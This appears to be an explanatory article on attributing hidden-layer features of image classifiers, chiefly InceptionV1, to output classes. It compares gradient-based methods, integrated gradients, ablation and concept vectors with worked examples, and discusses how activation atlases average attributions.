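# Linking Neural Network Features to Output Classes, and How Far the Links Can Be Trusted at Different Layers

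## What does it mean for a hidden feature to support a class?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "fireboat" or "lemon". Most classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple calculations whose settings, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures. The hidden layers are the stages of calculation between the pixels and the scores. Parts of these layers respond to recognisable things such as curves, fur or water, and researchers call these parts features. Feature attribution means estimating how much a feature raised or lowered a class's score.

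Linking hidden features to output classes typically produces claims like "this window detector supports *fireboat*". Such a claim can mean several things, and how far it can be trusted depends partly on which layer the detector is in.

### From pixels to class scores

Much of the research on this subject uses a single network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Going deeper with convolutions*, and it won that year's classification contest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose contest version has 1,000 classes. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) chose it for their demonstrations in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. For the same reason, results from it may not carry over to other networks.

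InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights. Most of them belong to nine larger blocks, which later researchers label mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b. Researchers usually treat each block as one layer. The network is convolutional, so it runs the same learned detectors, called channels, at every position of the image. The output of a layer is therefore a three-dimensional array of numbers, called activations, with two axes for position and one for the channel. Mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, has 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels. One picture produces 196 activation vectors there, each 512 numbers long, or about 100,000 activations in all. After every convolution the network replaces negative values with zero, an operation called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), so no activation is negative.

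In its last steps, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels of mixed5b over its 49 positions, and these averages form the penultimate layer. Each class's score, called its logit, is a weighted sum of these averages. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one.

The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation rises slightly and the rest of its layer stays the same. At mixed5b, this rate is the same for every picture. If a channel has a weight of 2 for "fireboat", an activation of 4.9 at one position adds 4.9 / 49 × 2 = 0.2 to the fireboat logit in any picture. In earlier layers the rate varies, because a ReLU passes on a small change only when its input is positive, and which inputs are positive depends on the picture. Most attribution methods combine activations with gradients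 in some way.

### Detecting, accompanying, contributing

When people say that a feature "is about" a class, they may be talking about what makes the feature fire, whether its firing correlates with the class in the data, or whether its firing raises the class's logit. Attribution measures only the effect on the logit, and evidence about the other two is a poor substitute for measuring that effect.

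What makes a unit fire is a matter of its input side, or receptive field. The term comes from neuroscience, where it means the region of stimulus space that causes a neuron to respond. In work on convolutional networks it often has a narrower, spatial sense. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, reserve "receptive field" for the patch of the previous layer that a unit reads from, and use "effective receptive field" for the area of the original image that can possibly influence it, while noting that the literature often mixes the two up. Their rule for the width R of that area at layer k is

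R(k) = R(k−1) + (f(k) − 1) × s(1) × … × s(k−1),

where f is the width of the filter and s the stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step. Applying the rule to the filter sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, and following the widest filter in each block, gives the windows in this table. The features are those that Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, describe.

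| Layer | Positions | Channels | Widest window in the image | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 pixels | textures, simple patterns |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 299 pixels | eyes, leaves, water |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 363 pixels | windows, cranes, water |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 715 pixels | close to whole classes |

The pictures are only 224 pixels wide, so a unit near the middle of mixed4c can already depend on any pixel. These outer limits don't show which pattern inside the window matters, so from here on "receptive field" is used more broadly to mean everything about the input that makes a unit fire. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes how receptive fields in this sense change with depth in convolutional networks, from edges in early units through more complex textures to class-specific patterns in the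 final layer.

A neuron's connections to later stages are called its "projective field". Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, concluded that one must look at these connections, as well as at what makes the neuron fire, to identify its function. They trained a small network to work out the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading, and its units developed receptive fields much like those of visual cortex neurons that scientists commonly took for edge or bar detectors. Anyone who had looked only at what made the units fire would have guessed their function wrongly. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, extend the term to a unit's whole effect on the output. On their account, a unit's contribution combines its receptive field and its projective field, that is, how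 strongly a given image drives the unit and how its activity affects the output through the later layers.

A feature can be active on pictures of a class without supporting the class. A common way to find features that go along with a class is to average activations over many pictures of it and see which channels stand out. Suppose two channels of the penultimate layer stand out for fireboats, one that fires on jets of water and one that fires on open sky. The average doesn't show whether either channel supports the class. If the water channel has a weight of 2 for "fireboat" and the sky channel a weight of 0, only the water channel does. If the sky channel's weight is −1, it lowers the fireboat score whenever it fires. Melander and colleagues found something similar in ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, where a highly active unit can lower the output. Activations after a ReLU are never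 negative, so the sign of a unit's effect comes from its projective field.

Conversely, a feature can raise the logit of a class that it shows no trace of. Carter and colleagues found attributions to "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus" among mixed4c features that respond to lakes and oceans, even with no animal in view. These attributions are accurate, because the network uses water as evidence for things that live in it.

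A feature can also raise a class's logit while lowering its probability relative to another class. In mixed4d, a cluster of activations for windows has a strong attribution to "fireboat" and a stronger one to "streetcar". Suppose the windows add 1 to the fireboat logit and 2 to the streetcar logit. Under the softmax, fireboat's probability relative to streetcar's drops to e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, of what it was. The windows support "fireboat" in the sense of attribution, but on their own they make it less likely than "streetcar". Other features, such as the water background, separate the two classes.

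### What counts as one feature

So far "feature" has meant a single detector, but a layer can be divided in several ways. The smallest unit is one channel at one position, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats as a neuron. A coarser unit is a whole channel across all positions, which many writers also call a neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) prefer directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case of a direction. An algorithm can also gather positions and channels that are active together into a few groups. These groups summarise one picture well, but each new picture needs its own, so a group's class label does not carry over to other pictures.

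The choice matters because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that cats and cars share and concluded that there was none. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and Dreyer (2024) notes in *PURE* that they make any interpretation ambiguous. Labeling the mixed4e neuron "cat" would be right for some pictures and wrong for others. A feature that is fairly clean in one layer can also be mixed with others in the next. Mixed4c has a fairly clean car detector, but the following layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. One of those dog detectors could therefore have a positive attribution to a car class because it carries part of the car feature.

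In a milder case, a detector responds to different things that look alike. Carter and colleagues describe one that responds to both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink inner mouth of a shark. Its strongest attribution is to "baseball", but it is also among the features the network uses for "great white shark".

### One picture or a class in general

An attribution belongs to one picture. For each activation vector there is an attribution vector with 1,000 entries, one for each class, and its values generally depend on what surrounds the patch in question. A made-up example shows why. Let a later unit add to the fireboat logit the amount

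max(0, windows + water − 1.5),

and take two pictures in which the window feature has an activation of 1. In one of them the water feature also stands at 1. The sum is above the threshold, the gradient for windows is 1, and multiplying activation by gradient gives an attribution of 1. In the other picture there is no water. The sum stays below the threshold, a slightly stronger window signal would change nothing, and the attribution is 0. The windows are equally visible in both.

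The claim that windows support *fireboat* then covers many pictures, and their attributions are usually combined by averaging. Carter and colleagues built an activation atlas, a map of a layer's common activations, from one randomly chosen activation vector from each of a million ImageNet training pictures. They labelled each cell of the atlas by averaging the attribution vectors of similar activations. Such an average depends on the pictures as well as the network. The windows in the example would look like strong evidence for a fireboat if the pictures were harbour scenes, but like no evidence if they were city streets.

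### Three senses of reliable

When researchers call an attribution reliable, they may mean any of the following.

- Fidelity: the attribution predicts what happens when someone actually changes the feature. If windows have an attribution of 2 to "fireboat", deleting them should lower the fireboat logit by about 2.
- Stability: the attribution barely moves under small changes of input, training run or method settings. Brightening the photograph by one per cent should not turn the 2 into −1.
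- Agreement between methods: different ways of calculating the attribution give similar answers. Two methods should both come out near 2 for the same windows in the same picture.

Most users want fidelity, which takes the most work to check. Carter and colleagues tested it roughly. Guided by the attributions of the baseball-and-shark detector, they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top class changed to "great white shark". They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 pictures each, and the classification changed to the intended class in about two pictures out of five. The attributions therefore had predictive value, but a pasted patch alters many features at once, so the test provides little evidence about the exact size of any one attribution. Ablation, which sets a feature to zero or to a typical value inside the network, is more direct. Melander and colleagues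 removed about 2 per cent of the channels in a layer of ResNet-50, chosen for their contributions to the class "black widow". Accuracy fell sharply on black widows but barely fell on other classes.

The same team's work also shows how little the other kinds of check can establish. To test stability, they took the tool that sorts contributions into patterns, retrained it from a new random starting point, and got nearly identical results. This tests only one step of the method and doesn't show whether the results would hold for a newly trained classifier. They also calculated contributions with three methods, and each time the contributions were concentrated in fewer places than the activations were. But the methods could agree on this general result and still rank individual channels quite differently.

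Neither agreement nor stability implies fidelity, though agreement is an appealing test because there is seldom a known right answer to compare with. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that no approach to attribution is clearly the correct one. Suppose that a water feature with activation h adds min(h, 1) to the fireboat logit. In a picture with h = 3, a slight change in h does not affect the logit, so the gradient and activation times gradient are both 0. They are exactly 0 for every picture with h above 1, and would also be 0 in a second network that had learned the same function. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input, also returns 0 as long as the noise is small. Yet setting the water feature to zero lowers the logit by 1. Integrated gradients correctly gives 1 by averaging the gradient between a baseline of 0 and the actual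 activation of 3, then multiplying by the difference. The gradient is 1 for the first third of that range and 0 after that, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives 1.

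## How is a hidden feature's contribution to a class calculated?

Every attribution method compares what a network did with what it would have done if a feature had been weaker or absent. The methods differ in how they work out the second part, and the windows-and-water example from the previous section shows how far apart their answers can be. With the later unit's effect doubled, the fireboat score is

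S = 2 · ReLU(w + v − 1.5),

where w and v are the activations of the windows and the water. In the picture where both are 1, S = 2 × 0.5 = 1. Neither unit could have lifted the score above zero alone. Activation times gradient credits the windows with 2, integrated gradients with 0.5 and ablation with 1, and none of these is a miscalculation.

### Activation times gradient

The simplest estimate for a unit with activation h and a class c is

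attribution = h × ∂logit(c)/∂h.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain why the gradient alone is not enough to calculate a contribution. In their example, a person's capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second investment returns nearly ten times as much per dollar. But if the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produces 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. The gradient is like the return per dollar, which must be multiplied by the amount invested to get the contribution.

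The contribution of a whole activation vector is the sum of these products, which is the dot product of the activations and their gradients. Calculating it for one class takes little compute. A forward pass through the network gives the activations, and a backward pass from the class's logit towards the input gives the gradients for all the units on the way. Each class needs its own backward pass, so a full attribution vector for ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes 1,000 of them.

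The method assumes that the gradient at the actual activation stays the same as the activation falls to zero. In the example, w + v is past the threshold, so the gradient is 2 for each unit and each gets a contribution of 1 × 2 = 2. Together they get 4, although the score is only 1. The assumption fails because the score reaches zero once w has fallen by half, and lowering w further changes nothing.

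*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes the same overshoot for a network that computes max(0, y − 1). At y = 1.01, the output is 0.01, but activation times gradient gives 1.01. The paper's own example puts y just below 1, where the gradient is 0 and the overshoot doesn't occur. The opposite error occurs when a feature has saturated. In the previous section, the method returned 0 for the water feature with the ceiling of 1, even though that feature mattered.

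The surplus in the windows-and-water example comes entirely from the constant −1.5. A constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs is called a bias. If the bias gets its own attribution, −1.5 × 2 = −3, the attributions add up to the correct total, 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, writes this out for any layer of a ReLU network. The logit equals the sum of activation times gradient over the layer, plus the sum of bias times gradient over every bias in the layers after it.

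The missing bias terms can be large. For a photograph of a gazelle, ResNet-50 gave the gazelle class a logit of 18.3, but the attributions in many layers added up to a negative number. After Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases and retrained the network, the attributions in every layer added up to the new logit of 20.2. InceptionV1 seems to depend on its biases much less, since setting them all to zero lowered its accuracy by no more than about 1 per cent. But accuracy is an imprecise measure of this dependence, because logits can shift a good deal without changing which one is largest.

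### Noisy gradients and two ways to smooth them

Gradients in a convolutional network can also change abruptly between neighbouring positions. One cause is max pooling, which shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest activation in each small window. Suppose a window holds the activations 3.0, 2.9, 0.1 and 0, and the gradient arriving from later layers is 1. The 3.0 gets the whole gradient because only the largest activation affects the output. Activation times gradient is then 3.0 for that position and 0 for the position with 2.9. If slightly different lighting raised the 2.9 to 3.1, that position would get all the credit instead. Pooling windows can also overlap so that some positions belong to more windows than others, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

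*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* corrects for this when it calculates attribution by position. It spreads the gradient over the window in proportion to activation and also cancels the checkerboard. In the example, the four activations get shares of 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 and 0, and their attributions become 1.50, 1.40, almost 0 and 0. A small change in lighting now changes the attributions only slightly.

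The correction improves stability but not necessarily fidelity. The corrected values no longer come from the network's own gradient. Deleting the largest activation would lower the maximum by only 0.1, from 3.0 to 2.9, and neither 3.0 nor 1.5 is close to that difference. The article's stated aim was only to keep noise from dominating its diagrams.

Grad-CAM smooths the gradient by averaging it over all positions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first calculate a weight for each channel k and class c,

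α(k, c) = average over positions of ∂logit(c)/∂A(k),

where A(k) is the channel's activation at each position. They then build a heat map of the image:

L(c) = ReLU(Σ over channels of α(k, c) × A(k)).

The outer ReLU removes positions whose net contribution to the class is negative. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class. The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

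Grad-CAM assumes that a channel has the same effect on the class score wherever it fires. Suppose a channel that detects windows has an activation of 1 on the left of a picture and 0 on the right, while the gradient is 3 on the left and −1 on the right. Activation times gradient gives the windows on the left an attribution of 3. Grad-CAM gives them 1, because it averages the gradient over both sides, including the right, where there are no windows.

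Selvaraju and colleagues designed the method for the last convolutional layer, where this matters least, and checked it mainly by testing whether the heat maps highlight the right object. On VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had a localisation error of 56.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for maps of the plain gradient. These results are evidence about positions, but they give little indication of whether the weight of any one channel is right. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes its attribution method as similar to Grad-CAM, but the method doesn't average over positions, and it uses the softened pooling gradient to reduce noise.

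### Integrated gradients in a hidden layer

Neither kind of smoothing deals with thresholds and saturation. Integrated gradients do, because they replace the gradient at the actual activation with its average along a path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for inputs such as pixels. For a hidden layer with activations h and a baseline h′, the formula for unit i is

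attribution(i) = (h(i) − h′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂logit(c)/∂h(i) dα, with the gradient taken at h′ + α(h − h′).

All the activations move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. In the example with a baseline of zero, w and v both equal α, so their sum passes 1.5 only when α exceeds 0.75. The gradient for each unit is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 2 for the last quarter. It averages 0.5, so each unit's contribution is 0.5.

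These two numbers add up to S, a property called completeness. This holds because, at each small step along the path, each unit adds its gradient times the distance it has just moved to the score. A unit's contribution is the sum of these amounts over all steps, so the contributions of all units add up to the total rise in the score.

The contributions add up to the difference between S and the score at the baseline. Here that difference equals S because the baseline is zero and the score at zero is zero. If the baseline were a typical activation of 0.9 for both units, the score would start at 0.6. Each unit would contribute 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the total would be the remaining 0.4. The user therefore has to decide what counts as a feature's absence before calculating contributions, and researchers disagree about the choice.

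Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic, since a computer can only average over a limited number of points. With ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0, three lie beyond the threshold and each unit's contribution is 0.6. The total of 1.2 doesn't match the change in the output, so the path needs more points. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) timed a hidden-layer version on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It took 564 seconds with 10 points and 1,083 seconds with 100, while multiplying a single gradient by the difference from the baseline took 14 seconds. They attributed part of the gap to inefficient batching in their own code.

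Completeness does not determine each unit's share of the total. Suppose the path first raises the windows unit from 0 to 1, then the water unit. The windows unit alone never reaches the threshold, so it gets 0 and the water unit gets the whole 1. In the reverse order, the windows unit gets 1 and the water unit gets 0, and this split is also complete.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that paths other than the straight line keep completeness but may lose symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features get equal shares. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that early claims that integrated gradients was the only method with the right properties have counterexamples. It shows that the method is unique under further conditions. One sufficient set of conditions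 is completeness, linearity, a zero for any input that the function ignores, and symmetric monotonicity. The even split of 0.5 and 0.5 is therefore partly a convention about fair division, and a user who rejects the conditions has no reason to prefer it.

In a hidden layer the choice of path is a practical matter. Dhamdhere and colleagues draw the straight line in the image, from a black picture to the actual one, and calculate how much of each pixel's attribution flows through a given hidden unit. They call this the unit's conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that it equals integrated gradients along whatever curve the hidden activations trace while the picture brightens:

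conductance(i) = ∫₀¹ ∂logit(c)/∂h(i) × dh(i)/dα dα.

If the brightening switched on the windows well before the water, this version would give the windows nothing.

The alternative is to draw the straight line in the hidden layer itself. *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations* (Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues, 2022) does this for a classifier of Mars rover images and sets the baseline to zero, because a ReLU cannot output anything lower. This method is simpler and needs no further passes through the earlier layers. But the line can pass through combinations of activations that no picture would produce, whereas the curve at least comes from darkened versions of real pictures.

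DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients with less computation by replacing each ReLU's gradient with its average slope between the baseline and the actual input. In the example, the ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0.5 and its output from 0 to 0.5, so the average slope is 0.25. Multiplying by the outer 2 gives 0.5 per unit, the same as integrated gradients, from a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods agree closely except in networks that multiply features together. DeepLIFT's drawback is that two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions if they are built differently.

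### Ablation

Ablation skips the gradient and changes the network directly:

attribution(i) = logit(c) − logit(c) with h(i) set to zero or to a reference value.

In the example, removing either unit lowers the sum to 1, which is below the threshold, so the score falls from 1 to 0. Each unit therefore gets a contribution of 1, and the two contributions add up to 2, twice the original score.

Testing features by removing them takes a separate forward pass for each feature, whereas gradient methods take a backward pass for each class. Each forward pass gives the removed feature's effect on all 1,000 classes. For mixed4c, that means 512 passes to test each channel and about 100,000 to test each channel at each position, although only the layers after mixed4c have to be rerun. The method assumes that the chosen replacement value represents the feature's absence, and that the network still behaves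 sensibly when one feature is removed and everything around it stays the same. The network was not trained on such cases, for example a fireboat whose windows disappear while the rest of the boat remains.

Ablation measures an actual change in the output, so researchers often use it to judge other methods. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this with GoogLeNet on 100 validation images, removing one channel at a time and recording how far the logit of the top class fell. These drops had a correlation of 0.92 with activation times gradient, 0.79 with conductance and 0.07 with activation alone, which is good evidence that a channel's activation is a poor guide to its contribution.

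The gap between the first two is harder to interpret because, according to the same paper, removing one channel at a time is close to taking a gradient in one large step, so the test favours gradient methods. Conductance did well when several channels were removed at once. On average, removing the 3.7 channels with the highest conductance was enough to change the predicted class.

The three methods give three pairs of numbers because they deal with different questions.

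| Method | Windows | Water | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 2 | 2 | 4 | How much would the score fall if the present rate held down to zero? |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | How much of the score arises through each unit as both grow together from zero? |
| Ablation to zero | 1 | 1 | 2 | How much would the score fall if only this unit disappeared? |

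The first pair exceeds S because the calculation leaves out the threshold. The ablation pair exceeds S because both units are needed to produce the score, so removing either one eliminates the entire score and the same point is counted twice. If either unit had been enough alone, removing one would have changed little, and ablation would have underestimated both contributions.

No pair of numbers can predict every ablation in the example. The windows' number and the water's number would each have to be 1, but their sum, which should predict the effect of removing both, would also have to be 1. Ancona and colleagues generalize this requirement in a test called Sensitivity-n, which a method passes if, for every group of n features, the attributions add up to the change caused by removing the group. Ablation passes by construction for n = 1, and integrated gradients from zero pass when n is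 the total number of features. The methods in the table pass for every n only if the model is linear, in which case they all give the same attributions.

In between, the results are mixed. When Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from a handwritten digit, ablation was better at identifying the first few important pixels, but after about 20 deletions the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. For hidden units, Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10 per cent of neurons furthest from their reference values and compared the actual change in the score with the sum of the attributions. In the second convolutional layer of their digit network, the average error was 255.7 for integrated gradients and 255.3 for a single gradient times the difference from the reference, though they warn against expecting the two methods to match so closely elsewhere. Completeness didn't help integrated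 gradients here because it applies to the sum over all the neurons, not over a tenth of them. DeepLIFT, with a special rule in the network's last layers, had a much lower average error of 145.7.

### Concept vectors

The methods so far start from the network's own units. A user may care about a concept, such as stripes, that no single unit represents. The user can then look for a direction in activation space that corresponds to that concept.

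Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method of this kind called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. The user collects pictures that show the concept, about 30 of them in some of the experiments, and a set of random pictures. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in the chosen layer. The direction at right angles to its dividing boundary is the concept vector u. For each picture of a class, the sensitivity of the class to the concept is

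sensitivity = ∇logit(c) · u,

the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this rate is positive.

Training on any two sets of pictures yields a vector, even if the pictures meant to show the concept were chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

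TCAV measures sensitivity, which corresponds to the return per dollar in the investment example. In a picture with strong windows and no water (w = 2, v = 0), if the concept vector for water points along v, the score is 1 and the sensitivity to water is 2. But water contributes nothing to this picture, and activation times gradient and ablation both correctly give it 0. The TCAV score also doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivity. A concept that raises the logit at a rate of 0.001 in nine pictures out of ten gets the same score, 0.9, as one that raises it at a rate of 10 in nine out of ten.

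De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, set out to turn concept vectors into real contributions by combining them with integrated gradients. Their formula for a concept and a class c is

a = Σ over positions of [ M × Σ over channels of p(i) × G(i) ],

and its three ingredients are as follows.

- p(i) is how strongly channel i goes with the concept. It starts as the channel's average activation on the concept pictures minus its average on random ones. Negative values become zero, and the largest becomes 1.
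- M is how clearly the concept appears at a given position of the picture, on a scale that runs from 0, for what is typical of random pictures, to 1, for what is typical of the concept pictures.
- G(i) is the integrated gradient of channel i at that position, with a baseline of zero. Negative values again become zero. The rest are scaled so that their total equals the rise in the class's logit from the baseline, divided by the largest such rise of any class.

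In the windows-and-water picture, the two units can be treated as two channels at a single position, with fireboat as the top class, so that G is 0.5 for each. A concept "harbour water" with p = 0.2 for windows, p = 1 for water and M = 0.8 scores 0.8 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.48. A concept "waterfront" with p = 1 for windows, p = 0.8 for water and M = 1 scores 0.9. Together they account for 138 per cent of the fireboat score. De Santis and colleagues say that such scores are not additive, because concepts overlap and the same channel can count towards several of them. The integrated gradients inside the formula satisfy completeness, but the concept scores it produces do not. The method also discards evidence against the class, so it cannot show that a concept lowered the class's score.

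With 300 points on the path, explaining one picture at seven layers took one to two minutes on a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card. Averaging across 200 pictures of a class took 5 to 30 minutes.

To test the method, De Santis and colleagues trained five small networks to tell cucumbers, taxis and zebras apart. In four of the training sets, a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the pictures carried a coloured tag with a letter for the class. They then showed the networks pictures with the wrong tags. The further a network's accuracy fell, the more it must have relied on the tags. The Visual-TCAV scores broadly matched this reliance. The score for the "Z" tag was almost zero in the network trained only on tagged pictures, which fits, because that network classified anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. The ordinary TCAV scores stayed high for both objects and tags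 in the networks trained with tags, although the networks' reliance on the two differed widely. This test is better than most because the right answer was approximately known, but it covers only three classes and the last convolutional layer.

### By position, by channel or by single unit

With any formula, a convolutional layer produces far more attributions than anyone can read. In mixed4c, one image produces about 100,000 activations, each with an attribution to every class, which makes about 100 million numbers. So researchers add them up, usually over all channels at a position or over all positions of a channel. A made-up layer with two positions and two channels shows what information this loses. The entries are attributions to "fireboat".

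| | Windows | Water | Total by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Right | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Total by channel | 0 | +2 | +2 |

The left and right of the picture each contain strong evidence both for and against the class, provided by different detectors. This evidence partly cancels when contributions are totaled by position, as in a heat map, so the two sides appear equally and mildly important. Windows raise the score on the left by as much as they lower it on the right, perhaps because those on the left sit above a hull and those on the right belong to a building. Their total by channel is therefore zero, which makes them appear irrelevant.

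*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes a similar point with a picture of a Labrador retriever. Knowing that the floppy-ear detector supported the class is much more interesting when we also know where the detector fired. Only the single units keep both kinds of information, but there are too many to inspect one by one.

With activation times gradient or integrated gradients, one can calculate the attribution of each unit first and add them up over any group of units afterwards. This doesn't work with ablation, because the effects of removing units separately may not add up to the effect of removing them together. In the windows-and-water example, removing either unit alone lowers the score by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, not 2. Anyone who wants the effect of a whole channel therefore has to choose that grouping before measuring and remove the whole channel at once.

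*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* sums the contributions of all channels at each position to get its attribution vectors. If one channel raises the score for "fireboat" and another at the same position lowers it, their contributions offset each other before the vectors are averaged over images.

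## What does averaging attributions over similar activations show?

An attribution vector describes one position in one picture. To link a feature to a class in general, researchers average the attribution vectors of many similar activations. The best-known example is the activation atlas, which Carter and colleagues introduced in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. The average shows which classes a group of activations supports on balance, but not whether the support comes from most of the pictures or only a few, or whether the same feature counts against the class in others.

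### From a million pictures to a labelled map

Carter and colleagues run a million ImageNet training pictures through InceptionV1. For each picture, they choose one random position in a layer, avoiding the edges because of boundary effects. They record the activation vector at that position, which has 512 numbers in mixed4c, and calculate its attribution vector using activation times gradient.

If only one position matters, a single forward calculation can give the attributions to all 1,000 classes, replacing the 1,000 backward passes described earlier. The calculation uses a linear approximation of the later layers that holds for the given picture. Its input is the activation vector at the chosen position, with zeros everywhere else.

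UMAP then turns the million activation vectors into points on a flat map. The algorithm is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours from the original 512 dimensions. A million points are still too many to take in at a glance (Carter, 2019), so a grid divides the map into cells. Each cell gets a picture made from the mean of its activation vectors, and a label naming the class with the highest value in the mean of its attribution vectors.

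To make the picture, a program adjusts an image step by step until the network's activation vector for it points in nearly the same direction as the cell's mean. This calculation doesn't use the class scores. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) summarises the atlas in five steps, none of which uses attribution, and *Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook for reproducing the atlas, draws the pictures without the labels. A clear picture of a window is therefore good evidence that the cell's activations have something in common, but it provides no evidence that they affect any class in the same way.

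### What a cell supports across contexts

Carter and colleagues interpret the average attribution as showing which classes a cell tends to support, "marginalizing over contexts". This means averaging over whatever surrounds the feature in the sampled pictures, with each context weighted by how often it occurs.

The windows-and-water example shows what this weighting does. Suppose a cell contains activations from ten pictures, each with a window activation of 1. As before, the fireboat score is 2 · ReLU(windows + water − 1.5), and the streetcar score uses road in place of water. Two pictures have water at 1, five have road at 1 and three have neither.

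| Pictures | Surroundings | Windows' attribution to "fireboat" | Windows' attribution to "streetcar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | water | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | road | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | neither | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of all 10 | | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The cell gets the label "streetcar", but in the two water pictures the windows support "fireboat" and have no effect on "streetcar". In three other pictures they support neither class. No picture in the group has an attribution of 0.4 or 1.0 to any class.

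In this example the network treats the two classes identically, so the label depends only on whether roads or water are more common. The mean of 0.4 comes from an effect of 2 in the 20% of pictures with water. The mean would also be 0.4 if the windows added 0.4 to the fireboat logit in every picture, though the network would then be using windows very differently.

In the real atlas, a feature with no class of its own is still labeled with whichever available class it helps most on average. ImageNet, for example, has very few classes for people, although many of its pictures contain them. Carter and colleagues found that the mixed4c cells showing people had attributions to things people use, such as "hammer" and "flute", to clothes such as "bow tie", and to activities such as "basketball". These attributions don't establish that the cells detect hammers. Cells showing bare ground had attributions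 to "sandbar", "doormat" and "ant".

Averaging removes some noise. In the max-pooling example, a slight change of lighting decided whether a position got an attribution of about 3 or 0. Over many pictures such jumps even out, and the mean falls somewhere in between. But averaging doesn't remove an error that goes the same way in every picture. In the table above, activation times gradient gives the windows an attribution of 2 in each picture where they matter, but removing them would lower the score by only 1. The mean effects of removal are therefore 0.2 for "fireboat" and 0.5 for "streetcar", half the average attributions, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. The removal effects happen to give the same label as the attributions because both classes have the same error.

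### When contexts disagree

So far no attribution has been negative. If a feature raises a logit in some contexts and lowers it in others, the average can be close to zero even though the feature matters in every picture. The coherence ratio measures how much has cancelled:

coherence ratio = size of the average attribution / average size of the individual attributions.

For a single class, size means absolute value. If a feature's attributions to a class in five pictures are 3, −2, 2, −3 and 1, their mean is 0.2 and their average size is 2.2, so the ratio is 0.2 / 2.2 = 0.09. For a second feature with attributions of 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, the mean and the average size are both 1.0, so the ratio is 1. An atlas would show the first feature as nearly irrelevant to the class, although its typical effect is more than twice as large as the second feature's.

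*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), a paper on using language models to simulate consumers, gives an extreme, made-up case in which opposite effects cancel in the average. Either of two edits to a question raises a score from −1 to 1 on its own, but making both edits returns it to −1. Each edit therefore has an effect of +2 without the other and −2 with it, so its average effect is zero. Averaging the absolute values would give 2.

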